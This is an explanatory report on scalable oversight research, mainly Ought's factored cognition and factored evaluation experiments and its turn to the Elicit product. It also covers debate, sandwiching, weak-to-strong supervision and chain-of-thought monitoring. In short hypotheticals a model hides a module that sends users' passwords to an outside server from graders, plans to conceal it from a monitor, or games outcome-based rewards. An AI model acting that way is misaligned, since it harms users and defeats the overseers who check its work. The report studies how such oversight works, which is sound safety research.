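# What decided the fate of scalable oversight programs at Ought, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

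## Scalable oversight, and how to judge what ended or sustained a program

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described the goal as reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance. Four organizations built sustained programs on the problem. Ought, a small research nonprofit, stopped its experiments and turned to making a product. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept oversight teams going. Any explanation of why the outcomes differed depends on what counts as the end of a program and what counts as evidence of why it ended or continued.

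### The supervision problem

AI companies steer their assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. This works when the raters can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A person grading that code could not reliably judge whether it does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model's answers about it are honest.

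The grader can still run the program, read the model's summary and sample a few files. Suppose the program passes every test, but a module the grader never opened copies users' passwords to an outside server. The grader gives the program a high mark, and training reinforces whatever produced the code, including the flaw. Over many rounds, flawed code earns as much reward as correct code when the grader misses the flaws.

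Google DeepMind's researchers call scalable oversight "amplified oversight". In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) say the goal is to supervise any single situation as closely as possible to the way a human would if they understood all the reasons behind the system's output. They chose the name partly because "scalable" can suggest overseeing very large numbers of situations, which is a separate problem.

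### The main approaches

Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent ones. For example, one person might check whether a single function in a program does what its description promises, and another whether the descriptions add up to the program the user requested, without anyone reading the whole program. In factored evaluation, a narrower version, an expert produces the answer and people split up only the work of checking it. Iterated amplification, a related proposal from 2018, turns the idea into a training method. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes it as combining answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question. All of this assumes that hard tasks can be divided without losing something visible only in the whole.

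Debate relies on an opponent to find the flaw in an AI system's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge. If one system declares a million lines of code safe, its opponent can point to the module that copies passwords, and the judge has to read only that module. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his coauthors treated as an empirical question for any particular setting. A known threat is the obfuscated argument, a dishonest argument split into so many hard steps that the honest opponent cannot find the flawed one. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

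Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to test oversight methods. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then use an oversight method to try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the outcome. In an example Bowman and colleagues took from Cotra, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that experts can still catch their mistakes.

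In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model takes the place of the human supervisor. It labels a set of examples, with some errors, and researchers train a much stronger model on those labels. They then measure how far this student exceeds its supervisor, usually as the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling that the student closes. Researchers hope that a model able to write complicated code already represents whether the code follows instructions, so that weak labels need only draw out this knowledge. Burns and colleagues write that scalable oversight techniques improve human supervision, while their own approach seeks good behavior beyond the reach of that supervision. But OpenAI ran the two as parts of one effort, so any history of that effort should include weak-to-strong work.

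Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning to detect bad behavior. A monitor might find the model planning to hide the password module without needing to understand the code. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose coauthors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, called this a new and fragile opportunity. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that models have to work through sufficiently difficult tasks in text, which exposes what they are doing. It adds that a change in training rewards, or an architecture that reasons without words, could take the readable text away.

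### What it means for a program to end

"The lab ended its oversight research" can mean that a named team no longer exists, that its people and compute went elsewhere, or that nobody pursues the question any more. The team's name alone doesn't show whether the work continued. A company can dissolve a team and move all its members and compute to another group that runs the same experiments. It can also keep the team's name on the organization chart while the senior researchers leave and the compute goes to the next product.

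Research on a question can continue after any one employer loses interest in it. Eight years after OpenAI researchers proposed debate, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reported that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no such gain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge who sees a debate can give a stronger model better reward labels. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the roles from sandwiching to software development, with a user who cannot reliably verify the result. These papers show that work on these questions continues, but not that a given company kept its staff on them.

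Announcements usually establish whether a team exists, and publications show whether anyone is still working on scalable oversight. Staffing and compute are much harder to track because companies seldom publish figures for individual research teams. Shah and colleagues reported that their team grew by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in 2024 up to October, which is more detail than most labs disclose. But those figures also cover interpretability and dangerous-capability testing, so the number of people working on oversight could have changed at a different rate.

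### Four candidate causes

Experimental results, personnel, commercial priorities, and timelines (beliefs about how soon AI systems of a given capability will exist) could each close a team or keep it open. Wang (2026) argues in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* that different causes may produce the same general type of outcome, but the details typically differ, and timing is among the most useful details for telling the causes apart. One of Wang's examples is the Soviet Union's decision not to use force in 1989. Scholars have credited the changing balance of material power, a changed ruling coalition, and the lessons Soviet leaders drew from Afghanistan. The political scientist Andrew Bennett favored the last explanation because the policy shifted when the leaders would have been absorbing those lessons.

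If experimental results decided a program's fate, the organization should have made its decision after a result, cited that result, and departed from its earlier plans. If a group always meant to stop after two years and does, citing its findings is little evidence that they decided the matter. What the organization cut should also roughly match what failed. Shah and colleagues wrote that they had hoped a better understanding of how networks learn would improve safety, that this had mostly not happened, and that they would invest no more in the area because they had more promising things to do. In the same post, they reported debate experiments that fell short of what theory suggested, but they planned more debate work. So even within one team, a disappointing result was not enough to end a line of research. Someone also had to judge whether the problem looked fixable and whether there was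 a better use of the time.

If personnel decided a program's fate, its course should follow arrivals and departures. Work should slow or stop after a particular person leaves, with no new finding in between, and similar work may start at that person's next employer. If a program loses its leaders and continues much as before, that is evidence against the explanation.

Commercial priorities should show up in how a company allocates resources. It might move compute promised to research into product training before the experiments are finished, or cut expensive long-term projects regardless of how well they are doing, and keep the parts that benefit customers. This evidence is hard to interpret because oversight methods can also be good for products. Burns and colleagues said one advantage of their setup was that success would make it more convenient to align present-day models. A company may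 therefore keep such a method because it worked, because it made money, or both.

If a change in timelines decided a program's fate, there should be evidence of a changed forecast, followed by a changed plan that makes sense only under the new forecast. Researchers who come to expect very capable systems within a few years have reason to drop a method that needs ten years of groundwork. They might turn to something usable on current models, or to automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research that makes AI systems safe. But a lab with the same forecast could also decide to spend more on oversight because it will be needed soon. A change in timelines therefore explains very little until someone can connect it to the choice of one method over another.

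### The hoop test and the smoking-gun test

Social scientists use the term "process tracing" for this close study of the evidence within a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out a standard way to grade such evidence, and two of its tests matter most here.

A hoop test is one that a true explanation must pass, so failing it rules the explanation out, but passing it only somewhat weakens the rival explanations. One hoop test for the claim that an experiment ended a program is whether the people in charge knew the result, at least in outline, when they decided. If managers reassigned a team in March and the experiment produced its first data in June, the data did not cause the reassignment. This test is easy to pass, though, because almost any research program has produced some disappointing finding by the time it closes.

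Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation and substantially weakens its rivals, while failing one counts only somewhat against it. Finding an internal memo, written before the closure, that gives a failed experiment as the reason would pass such a test. Organizations rarely release such memos, so the lack of one is little evidence against that explanation.

Collier warns against treating these categories rigidly, because the same evidence can be decisive or merely suggestive depending on what the researcher assumes. A likelihood ratio makes those assumptions explicit. It divides the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true by the probability of seeing it if the explanation is false. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) describes these probabilities as rational degrees of belief based on limited information.

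The numbers that follow are illustrative and come from no actual program. Suppose an observer starts out 30% confident that results decided a closure. The observer thinks a memo of the kind just described would become public 20% of the time if that were true, and 2% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.02 = 10. The rule for updating is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

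The prior odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. If a memo appears, multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 10 gives odds of about 4.3, or a probability of roughly 81%. If no memo appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.98, and the probability falls only from 30% to about 26%.

A public announcement that blames the same failed experiment is much weaker evidence than the memo, because the organization had a motive to give that reason whether or not it was true. An organization that closed the program because of the experiment would say so perhaps 60% of the time, but one that closed it to save money might also give the scientific explanation, perhaps 40% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the observer's estimate rises from 30% to only 39%.

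### The limits of the record

This arithmetic treats "results decided" and "something else decided" as exclusive alternatives, and real explanations seldom are. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science and shows that the same evidence can support different, sometimes contradictory, inferences once a researcher drops the assumption. The four causes can easily act through one another. A research leader may lose support inside the company because of a weak result and then resign. Executives who believe powerful AI is close may decide they need revenue and compute immediately. A turn toward products may drive out researchers, and their departure may end the team. Personnel is then the nearest cause and commercial priorities the earlier one, and reporting either alone would be misleading.

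Comparing the organizations is of limited help because there are only four, and they differ in size, funding, leadership and period all at once. Wang argues more generally that cases similar enough for a clean comparison are hard to find, since complex social processes nearly always have peculiarities that might matter. Judgments about what ended or sustained a program therefore have to be based mostly on the order of events within each organization.

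Nearly every statement about motive comes from someone with a stake in how it sounds. Companies want to protect their reputations and retain employees, and founders who change direction would like the change to look like learning. Departing staff may have grievances, but they may also be the only people who know what happened and are free to describe it, so their accounts should be discounted no more heavily than those of company spokespeople. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more credit. Shah and colleagues gained nothing obvious by reporting that their debate experiments had underperformed, whereas the growth of their team was good news for them to share.

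It helps to keep documented events, stated reasons and inferences apart. The date a researcher resigned is usually a matter of record. The researcher's complaint about a shortage of compute is a stated reason, and the conclusion that the shortage ended the program is an inference that needs its own support. Some of that support may never become available. A lab that drops a method after a failed experiment doesn't have to publish the failure, and if it doesn't, outsiders see only that the team has stopped publishing.

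## Ought tests factored cognition with human participants, 2018–2019

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded the nonprofit Ought to find ways of using machine learning to help people think. In its main project, factored cognition, Ought tested whether a group of people could solve a hard problem if each of them did one small piece of the work and nobody saw the whole.

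Ought explained factored cognition with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question about a field of physics they have never heard of, which is too little time to learn what they need. But they can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. Each copy can call on 100 more, and so on. Ought asked which tasks would still be impossible. Iterated amplification, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed, depends on the answer.

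People stood in for the AI systems because no language model of the time could reason about open-ended questions. Ought used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to build a system that split factual questions into parts and looked up each part on Google. The system answered about 30% of the questions in a standard dataset. Ought planned to have models take over the participants' work as the models improved. Success with people would have been more informative than failure, because a future AI system could complete far larger trees of subtasks than any group of volunteers could.

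The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave Ought $525,000, which it expected to last one to three years alongside a separate grant from Christiano. Christiano, whose idea Ought was testing, was also one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, and it listed his enthusiasm among its reasons for the grant, so the grant was not an independent endorsement of the idea. Open Philanthropy also recorded that Ought expected to become more "application-driven" over time, depending on how the research went, so a later move toward applications would not alone show that the experiments had failed.

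### Splitting up the task

By July 2018, Ought had run only informal tests in which one person did every step, and it conceded that it should already have tried basic experiments with several people. It ran its first group sessions at the end of the year. Ought (2018) described seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. Participants in nearly all of them worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each person saw one question or subquestion at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or break it into subquestions for others. Ought calls this factored generation because the group produces the answer itself.

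Questions that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, and the groups ran out of time on most of them. In a parallel project called Relay, participants worked one after another on math and programming puzzles, spending 10 minutes each and leaving notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four. Ought pointed out that some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so decomposition may not account for all of the failures.

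Ought described all of this work as exploratory, meant to improve its methods and not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard."

### Splitting up the evaluation

In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which participants compared answers instead of generating them. For example, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, a participant might decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer.

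Ought gave four reasons for the switch:

- Experts and trained models can already produce good answers to many questions, and rebuilding those answers from small pieces ignores that ability.
- Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.
- Generation needed extremely large trees of subquestions for any interesting task. Ought could shrink them by letting fully informed helpers answer most branches while an adversary chose the branch most likely to fail, but that was already close to factored evaluation.
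- An evaluation supplies a reward signal for training a model, whereas a demonstration shows good behavior without defining how much worse the alternatives are.

Only the third reason came from experiments. The results contributed to this change of direction, but Ought could have made much of the case for it without them.

In the new experiments, a judge had to work out what the author of an album review on the music site Pitchfork thought of the record. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers, one honest and one designed to mislead. Nobody could fake a quote from the review. The judge could ask up to six subquestions, and both experts answered each one. A different judge then chose between those answers in the same way, and the process continued until some judge could decide without asking more subquestions.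 In a June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller compared the judge to someone who needs advice from experts who care only about the score their answer receives. He admitted that the honest experts weren't yet rewarded for honesty and that Ought was relying on them to do the right thing.

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week in total, compared with about 100 hours in the whole second half of 2018. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. One tree ran for over two months, through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments by 22 people, without reaching an answer, so it couldn't be used to test whether the judge would have chosen correctly. Ought had also hoped that players would discover good strategies on their own, but many of their tactics suited only the rules of this game.

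Ought decided to design strategies in-house and test them on much smaller trees. William Saunders, who led its machine learning projects, proposed one in which the experts would first write out a complete argument in a standard format, and judges would then check it.

### The movie-review experiment

Saunders and his colleagues tested a version of this idea on Roger Ebert's movie reviews, and Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert, in this case an Ought employee, read a randomly chosen review and wrote a "root claim" about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One example was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then made the best case for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert rebutted each step with quotes from the review.

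Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw the claim alone, which tested whether they could guess the answer. At depth 1, they also saw supporting quotes and rebuttal quotes. At depth 2, they saw several subclaims supporting the claim and quotes supporting each subclaim, again with rebuttals.

Each judge of a depth-2 tree was supposed to see at most one step of it. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotes and estimate the probability that the subclaim was true. Another would see the root claim and its subclaims, assume the subclaims were true, and estimate the probability that the root claim was true. This is the main difference from debate as OpenAI had proposed it, where a judge usually sees the whole exchange.

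At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates and called the step valid if that value was above a chosen threshold. If any step failed, the method classified the root claim as false.

The following judgments are invented to show how the rule works on a depth-2 tree with three subclaims.

| Step | Four judges' estimates (%) | 1st percentile | 25th percentile |
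|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaims support root claim | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 60.3 | 67.5 |
| Quotes support subclaim A | 55, 75, 80, 95 | 55.6 | 70.0 |
| Quotes support subclaim B | 65, 75, 85, 90 | 65.3 | 72.5 |
| Quotes support subclaim C | 30, 40, 60, 80 | 30.3 | 37.5 |

With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, subclaim C fails at 37.5%, so the root claim counts as false. The same judgments pass every step with the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so the root claim counts as true. If the most skeptical judge of subclaim C had answered 10% instead of 30%, the root claim would count as false under both settings.

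### Results

Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analyzed 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 false. It cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, because it most wanted to avoid accepting false claims. Recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims it classified correctly. For each depth, Ought looked for the settings that gave the highest recall with precision above 80%. The first three rows below show those settings, and the last three show depth 2 with other settings.

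| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Judges who saw only the root claim performed at chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. At its best settings, depth 2 classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones.

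The standard Wilson formula gives a range of plausible values for the method's underlying accuracy:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 34/49, n is 49, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives a range of about 55% to 80%. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%, so the lower end is barely better than a rule that ignores the evidence. Precision is even less certain because the method accepted only 11 claims. Ten of those were correct, for which the same formula gives a range of about 62% to 98%.

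These ranges are still too favorable because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. In the depth-0 row, for example, judges had no evidence, yet the best settings gave perfect precision because only two claims were accepted and both happened to be true.

The winning depth-2 settings used the 1st percentile of the judges' estimates. With about seven or eight judges per step, that is almost exactly the lowest estimate anyone gave. An average tree received about 32 judgments, and one very skeptical judge could get its claim rejected. This makes it hard for false claims to pass, but it also helps explain why the method rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

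The settings mattered because judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimates were above 50% for most steps, including many that argued for something false. The estimates still gave some indication of which claims were false. Taking the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates for each step, nine trees for false claims had a step rated below 25%, compared with one tree for a true claim.

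### Why the method made mistakes

Ought examined the errors at the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. It counted nine false claims that the method accepted and 12 true claims that it rejected. The published precision, however, implies that the method accepted eight false claims.

In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim said a reviewer was glad that a movie's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the movie was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None established that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the reviewer actually admired the movie's artistic take on history. The opposing expert could not point out the gap, because a rebuttal had to be a quote from the review, and the review contained no statement that evidence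 was missing.

Other false claims survived because the evidence against them was spread across the whole review. Quotes calling a group of activists "rich kids" and "brats" made it plausible that they were high-school students. Details elsewhere showed that they were older, but no short passage made this clear.

The wrongly rejected claims often relied on evidence that a few short quotes couldn't convey. For example, a critic might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without ever using the word. Ought blamed indirect or ambiguous evidence for six of the 12 rejections. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight, and some rejections had both causes.

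Ought proposed letting rebuttals contain explanations as well as quotes, making each step simpler, having several people check the claims, and building larger trees. It had tried none of these fixes. Allowing explanations would directly address the China example. Larger trees are riskier because of the weakest-step rule. Suppose judges approve each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the others. A true claim with four steps would pass about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), but one with 20 steps would pass only about 12% of the time. Larger trees would therefore help only if smaller steps made judges far more reliable. With 20 steps, judges would have to approve each sound step about 98% of the time to get back to 66%.

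### What could follow from the result

The experiment gave neither doubters nor supporters of factored cognition much reason to change their minds, because both would have predicted roughly the results Ought got. Doubters could cite the avant-garde film as a case where meaning disappears when people divide up a text. Supporters could reply that the trees had at most a few steps and that the judges needed better instructions.

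The experiment was also weak support for the method. Factored cognition is supposed to let people handle harder problems by dividing the work further, but Ought could not show that depth 2 beat depth 1, even though some depth-2 judges were allowed to read more text. The experts had instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees, and they knew the purpose of the experiment. Ought listed all of these flaws itself, which makes its account more credible.

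Ought planned its next experiment to correct these flaws. People would write claims independently of the arguments for them, judges at every depth would read the same amount, and researchers would choose the settings in advance. Ought would then test whether deeper trees gave better answers. A clear improvement with depth would have supported factored cognition, and repeated failure to find one, with better-trained judges and larger trees, would have counted against it.

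In his June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller hoped for "relatively conclusive evidence" on limited sets of questions within about a year. Seven months later, Ought was still working out how to measure success. It had set aside a disappointing project before, in 2018, when it paused an attempt to predict people's considered judgments from their quick ones. Stuhlmüller had spent about 400 hours on that project for little scientific gain. That time, though, Ought published its reasons with the decision.

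Owain Evans, one of the researchers on the project, announced the movie-review results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). He wrote that the goal was to learn how viable iterated amplification, debate and related approaches are. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, later commented on the post that the experiments did "not seem very conclusive" and that he could find no further updates. He asked whether anyone knew what had happened.

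## Ought turns from experiments to Elicit, 2020–2026

Ought finished its experiments with human participants at the end of 2019. The last entry about them on its *Updates* page is the January 2020 report on movie reviews. The next entry announces $3.8 million in donations, and the one after that introduces forecasting as a new focus. Most later entries concern Elicit, the software product that Ought built and eventually turned into a separate company.

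Wei Dai left the only comment under Evans's announcement, and nobody replied to it there. He asked about the experiments and what their outcome implied about whether factored cognition could work as an approach to alignment. Over the next three years Ought gave many reasons for building Elicit, but they were mostly about the advantages of having a product and did not answer the second part of his question.

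### A forecasting tool, 2020

Elicit began as a tool for judgmental forecasting, the practice of predicting events by human judgment when there is too little data for a statistical model. A user could break a question into parts and assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes. Elicit turned these into a probability distribution and showed the user what else their numbers implied. People did nearly all the reasoning at first. Ought planned for language models to take over gradually, starting with small tasks such as finding related questions and ending with proposing full breakdowns of a question for the user to accept or reject.

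When Ought introduced Elicit in November 2020, it wrote that it wanted to make good reasoning abundant and that "human work is too expensive" for that. Ought was referring to the cost of supplying reasoning to the whole world, though people sometimes read the remark as the reason its experiments stopped. The experiments had also taken a lot of labor, but Ought didn't say that was why they stopped.

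In the same post, published ten months after the movie-review report, Ought still considered its old research question important. It argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies human examples, probably would not take models far beyond human ability. Reinforcement learning needs quick feedback, which is impossible for a task like forecasting events in 2030. Ought thought developers would likely need to add "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate" to exceed human performance.

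### The literature assistant, 2021–2022

In 2021 Ought moved from forecasting to academic literature. Its staff later explained that the hard part of many forecasts was the underlying research, which better forecasting software did little to help. The new Elicit found and summarized papers and answered questions about them. Ought had divided a literature review into tasks such as search, summarization and classification, and gave each task to a language model. In April 2022 Ought reported that Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users.

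Stuhlmüller wrote that training on human examples had reduced the early product's misrepresentations to about 10%, which he called "obviously still unacceptable." The possible remedies he listed included debate and splitting up the work of verification, both of which Ought had studied with human participants.

Around the end of 2021, one of Ought's founders described Elicit as the natural continuation of the earlier experiments. The founder said that language models could now do the steps that participants used to do, and that working on a real application had narrowed the gap between research assumptions and actual use. Ought gave this explanation about a year after the change, but it is more credible than most late explanations because Ought had said before 2020 that models would replace the participants as they improved. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a far more capable successor to GPT-2,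 and Ought discussed it in the November post.

Ought gave further reasons in August 2022, when it took questions from the public. It said that a product gave the team better feedback loops and attracted the people its research depended on, who cared about good reasoning and wanted to apply it to hard problems. Ought added that the team simply liked building things, and that it probably would not have made a product if it had been working on a more theoretical alignment problem. The team's liking for building is probably a sincere reason, since Ought had little to gain by admitting it. But Ought gave all these reasons almost two years after it turned to forecasting, and a team already enjoying its product would have found them easy to think of.

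### Supervising the process

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* contains the main safety argument for Elicit. A process-based system works through steps that people can understand, and people supervise those steps directly. An outcome-based system is trained as a whole on its final results.

Ought (2022) illustrated the difference with an AI system that advises a business. The outcome-based version learns from the returns on past trades, product launches and hiring decisions, so training favors whatever looks good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges good before the results are known. If a factory could raise its profits for five years by skipping maintenance, training on profits would reinforce advice to skip it until a machine failed. A supervisor reading the system's reasoning could object immediately.

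Ought expected two benefits from this. Developers could apply AI to questions whose outcomes nobody will see for decades, such as long-range policy. And because training would not reward results merely for looking good, it would be less likely to produce systems that game the measure of success. Ought also thought the industry would find it hard to abandon whichever approach it settled on, especially the outcome-based one, so it wanted to promote the alternative early.

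Elicit might break the question "Was this a double-blind study?" into narrower ones, until a model only had to decide whether a particular paragraph mentioned a placebo, which a person could check by reading it. In August 2022, someone asked whether the models answering these narrower questions might themselves be misaligned. Ought's staff replied that small models with limited memory had less room to hide knowledge from their supervisors, and that they still expected to use some end-to-end training. Using small models lowers the risk only while they are good enough for the work.

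The argument spread beyond Ought. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky cited it in an essay on how developers might align very powerful AI at short notice, although he said the idea came to him mainly through Paul Christiano. OpenAI tried a form of process supervision on math problems and found that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable. Its researchers did not know how far the result would extend beyond math, they wrote in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*.

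### Iterated decomposition

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, January 2023) presented Ought's own test of the approach and described how the team had improved the programs behind Elicit. A developer starts with a simple program that calls a language model a few times. One call might find the relevant section of a medical paper, and the next might identify the placebo the researchers used. The developer runs the program on papers with known answers and looks for the step that caused each error. If the model found the right section but misread it, the developer can split the second step further, give the model more context or have it reason in writing, and then run the test again.

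Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source program that records every call to the model and displays them as a tree. A developer can open any branch to see what the model received and what it answered.

Reppert and colleagues reported these accuracy figures on test sets that they had kept separate:

| Task | Simpler program | Refined program |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
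| Evaluate whether participants followed the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The paper attributed most of these large gains to helping the model make better use of long texts, so a newer model that handles long texts well might not need the help. It also cited a finding by other researchers that is relevant to any method of this kind. A language model got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time even when it answered every subquestion correctly. Writing out the reasoning or asking follow-up questions reduced these failures.

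*Iterated Decomposition* did not test Ought's original safety question, which was whether people could get trustworthy answers to questions they could not answer or check themselves. The supervisor was the developer, who always had the correct answer. A real test would have required hiding the answers from the developer and showing them only to whoever graded the result, as in sandwiching. Including an opponent who argued for wrong answers, as the movie-review experiment did, would also have helped.

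Reppert and colleagues tested whether decomposition could compete on accuracy. Accuracy matters for safety too, since companies are unlikely to adopt a safe method that performs badly. They expected outcome-based training to eventually "crush" process supervision unless someone built better tools for the latter.

### Wentworth's criticism

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published what he called a rant against problem factorization, his term for the general idea behind factored cognition. He addressed the part of Wei Dai's question that Ought had left open, but too late to influence Ought's pivot to Elicit.

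Wentworth accepted that some problems, such as manufacturing on an assembly line, divide well. But he argued that to align AI this way, people would have to divide nearly every problem and then its subproblems, and a single one they couldn't divide could ruin the effort. He thought ordinary organizations already showed how bad people are at this, and that this evidence took much less effort to gather than new experiments would.

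Wei Dai doubted that the evidence applied to the thought experiment behind factored cognition. The workers in it are copies of one person, so they share goals, and they can devote almost unlimited free labor to coordination. Economists blame much of the waste in real firms on conflicting interests, which the copies wouldn't have.

Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups where about 20 people broadly wanted the same thing and still struggled to coordinate. He also said the tree could fail without anyone meaning harm. Someone far down might ignore the assigned question and send back an urgent message about something else, persuasive enough that the people above pass it on. In an enormous tree this would happen many times, and the most persuasive messages would reach the top, whether or not they were true.

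Another commenter supported him with a story about a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and the arguments mostly stopped. Nobody had been cheating, so conflicting interests could not have been the whole problem. The housemates had lacked a quick way to tell each other what an activity was worth to them. Wei Dai did not dispute the story but pointed out that slow communication matters less when labor is free. He was skeptical of the scheme for other reasons and still thought Wentworth was too confident.

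Stuhlmüller objected to the criticism being written as a rant, which he said takes a one-sided position and leaves other people to correct it. Wentworth agreed but thought the time he saved justified it. Another commenter thought it was pointless to keep trading examples for and against factorization, and wanted the field to borrow practices such as preregistration, in which researchers commit to a prediction before they run an experiment. Wentworth replied that an endless supply of problems people can't divide would already be enough to defeat the approach.

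Some of Ought's results fit Wentworth's view. For example, participants mostly failed to solve the relay puzzles. But his examples come from organizations whose members can talk to each other for months, and he never showed that the same limits apply to a vast tree of identical workers. The experiment that Ought planned in January 2020, on whether deeper trees give better answers, would have given both sides relevant evidence.

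### From donations to venture capital

Philanthropists paid for the experiments and for the first years of Elicit. After its first grant, Open Philanthropy supported Ought again in November 2019 and gave it $1,593,333 more in 2020. In the 2020 grant text, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, Open Philanthropy described Ought as an organization that conducts research on factored cognition. Ought introduced its forecasting tool within the year. The largest grant, which the Future Fund made in May 2022, was specifically for building Elicit.

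| Date | Recipient | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Ought | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 |
| November 2019 | Ought | Open Philanthropy | About $1 million (inferred from its total) |
| 2020 | Ought | Donations announced together | $3.8 million (may include the next row) |
| 2020 | Ought | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 |
| May 2022 | Ought | Future Fund | $5 million |
| September 2023 | Elicit | Investors led by Fifty Years | $9 million |
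| 2025 | Elicit | Investors led by Spark Capital and Footwork | $22 million |

In 2022 a reader asked whether Ought should worry less about commercial success and more about designing safe systems. Ought answered that as a nonprofit it had no obligation to make money, and that it would pursue commercial success only as far as this helped people reason well. That August it was asking researchers who used Elicit to donate, and was considering commercial spin-offs. The Future Fund closed in November, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed.

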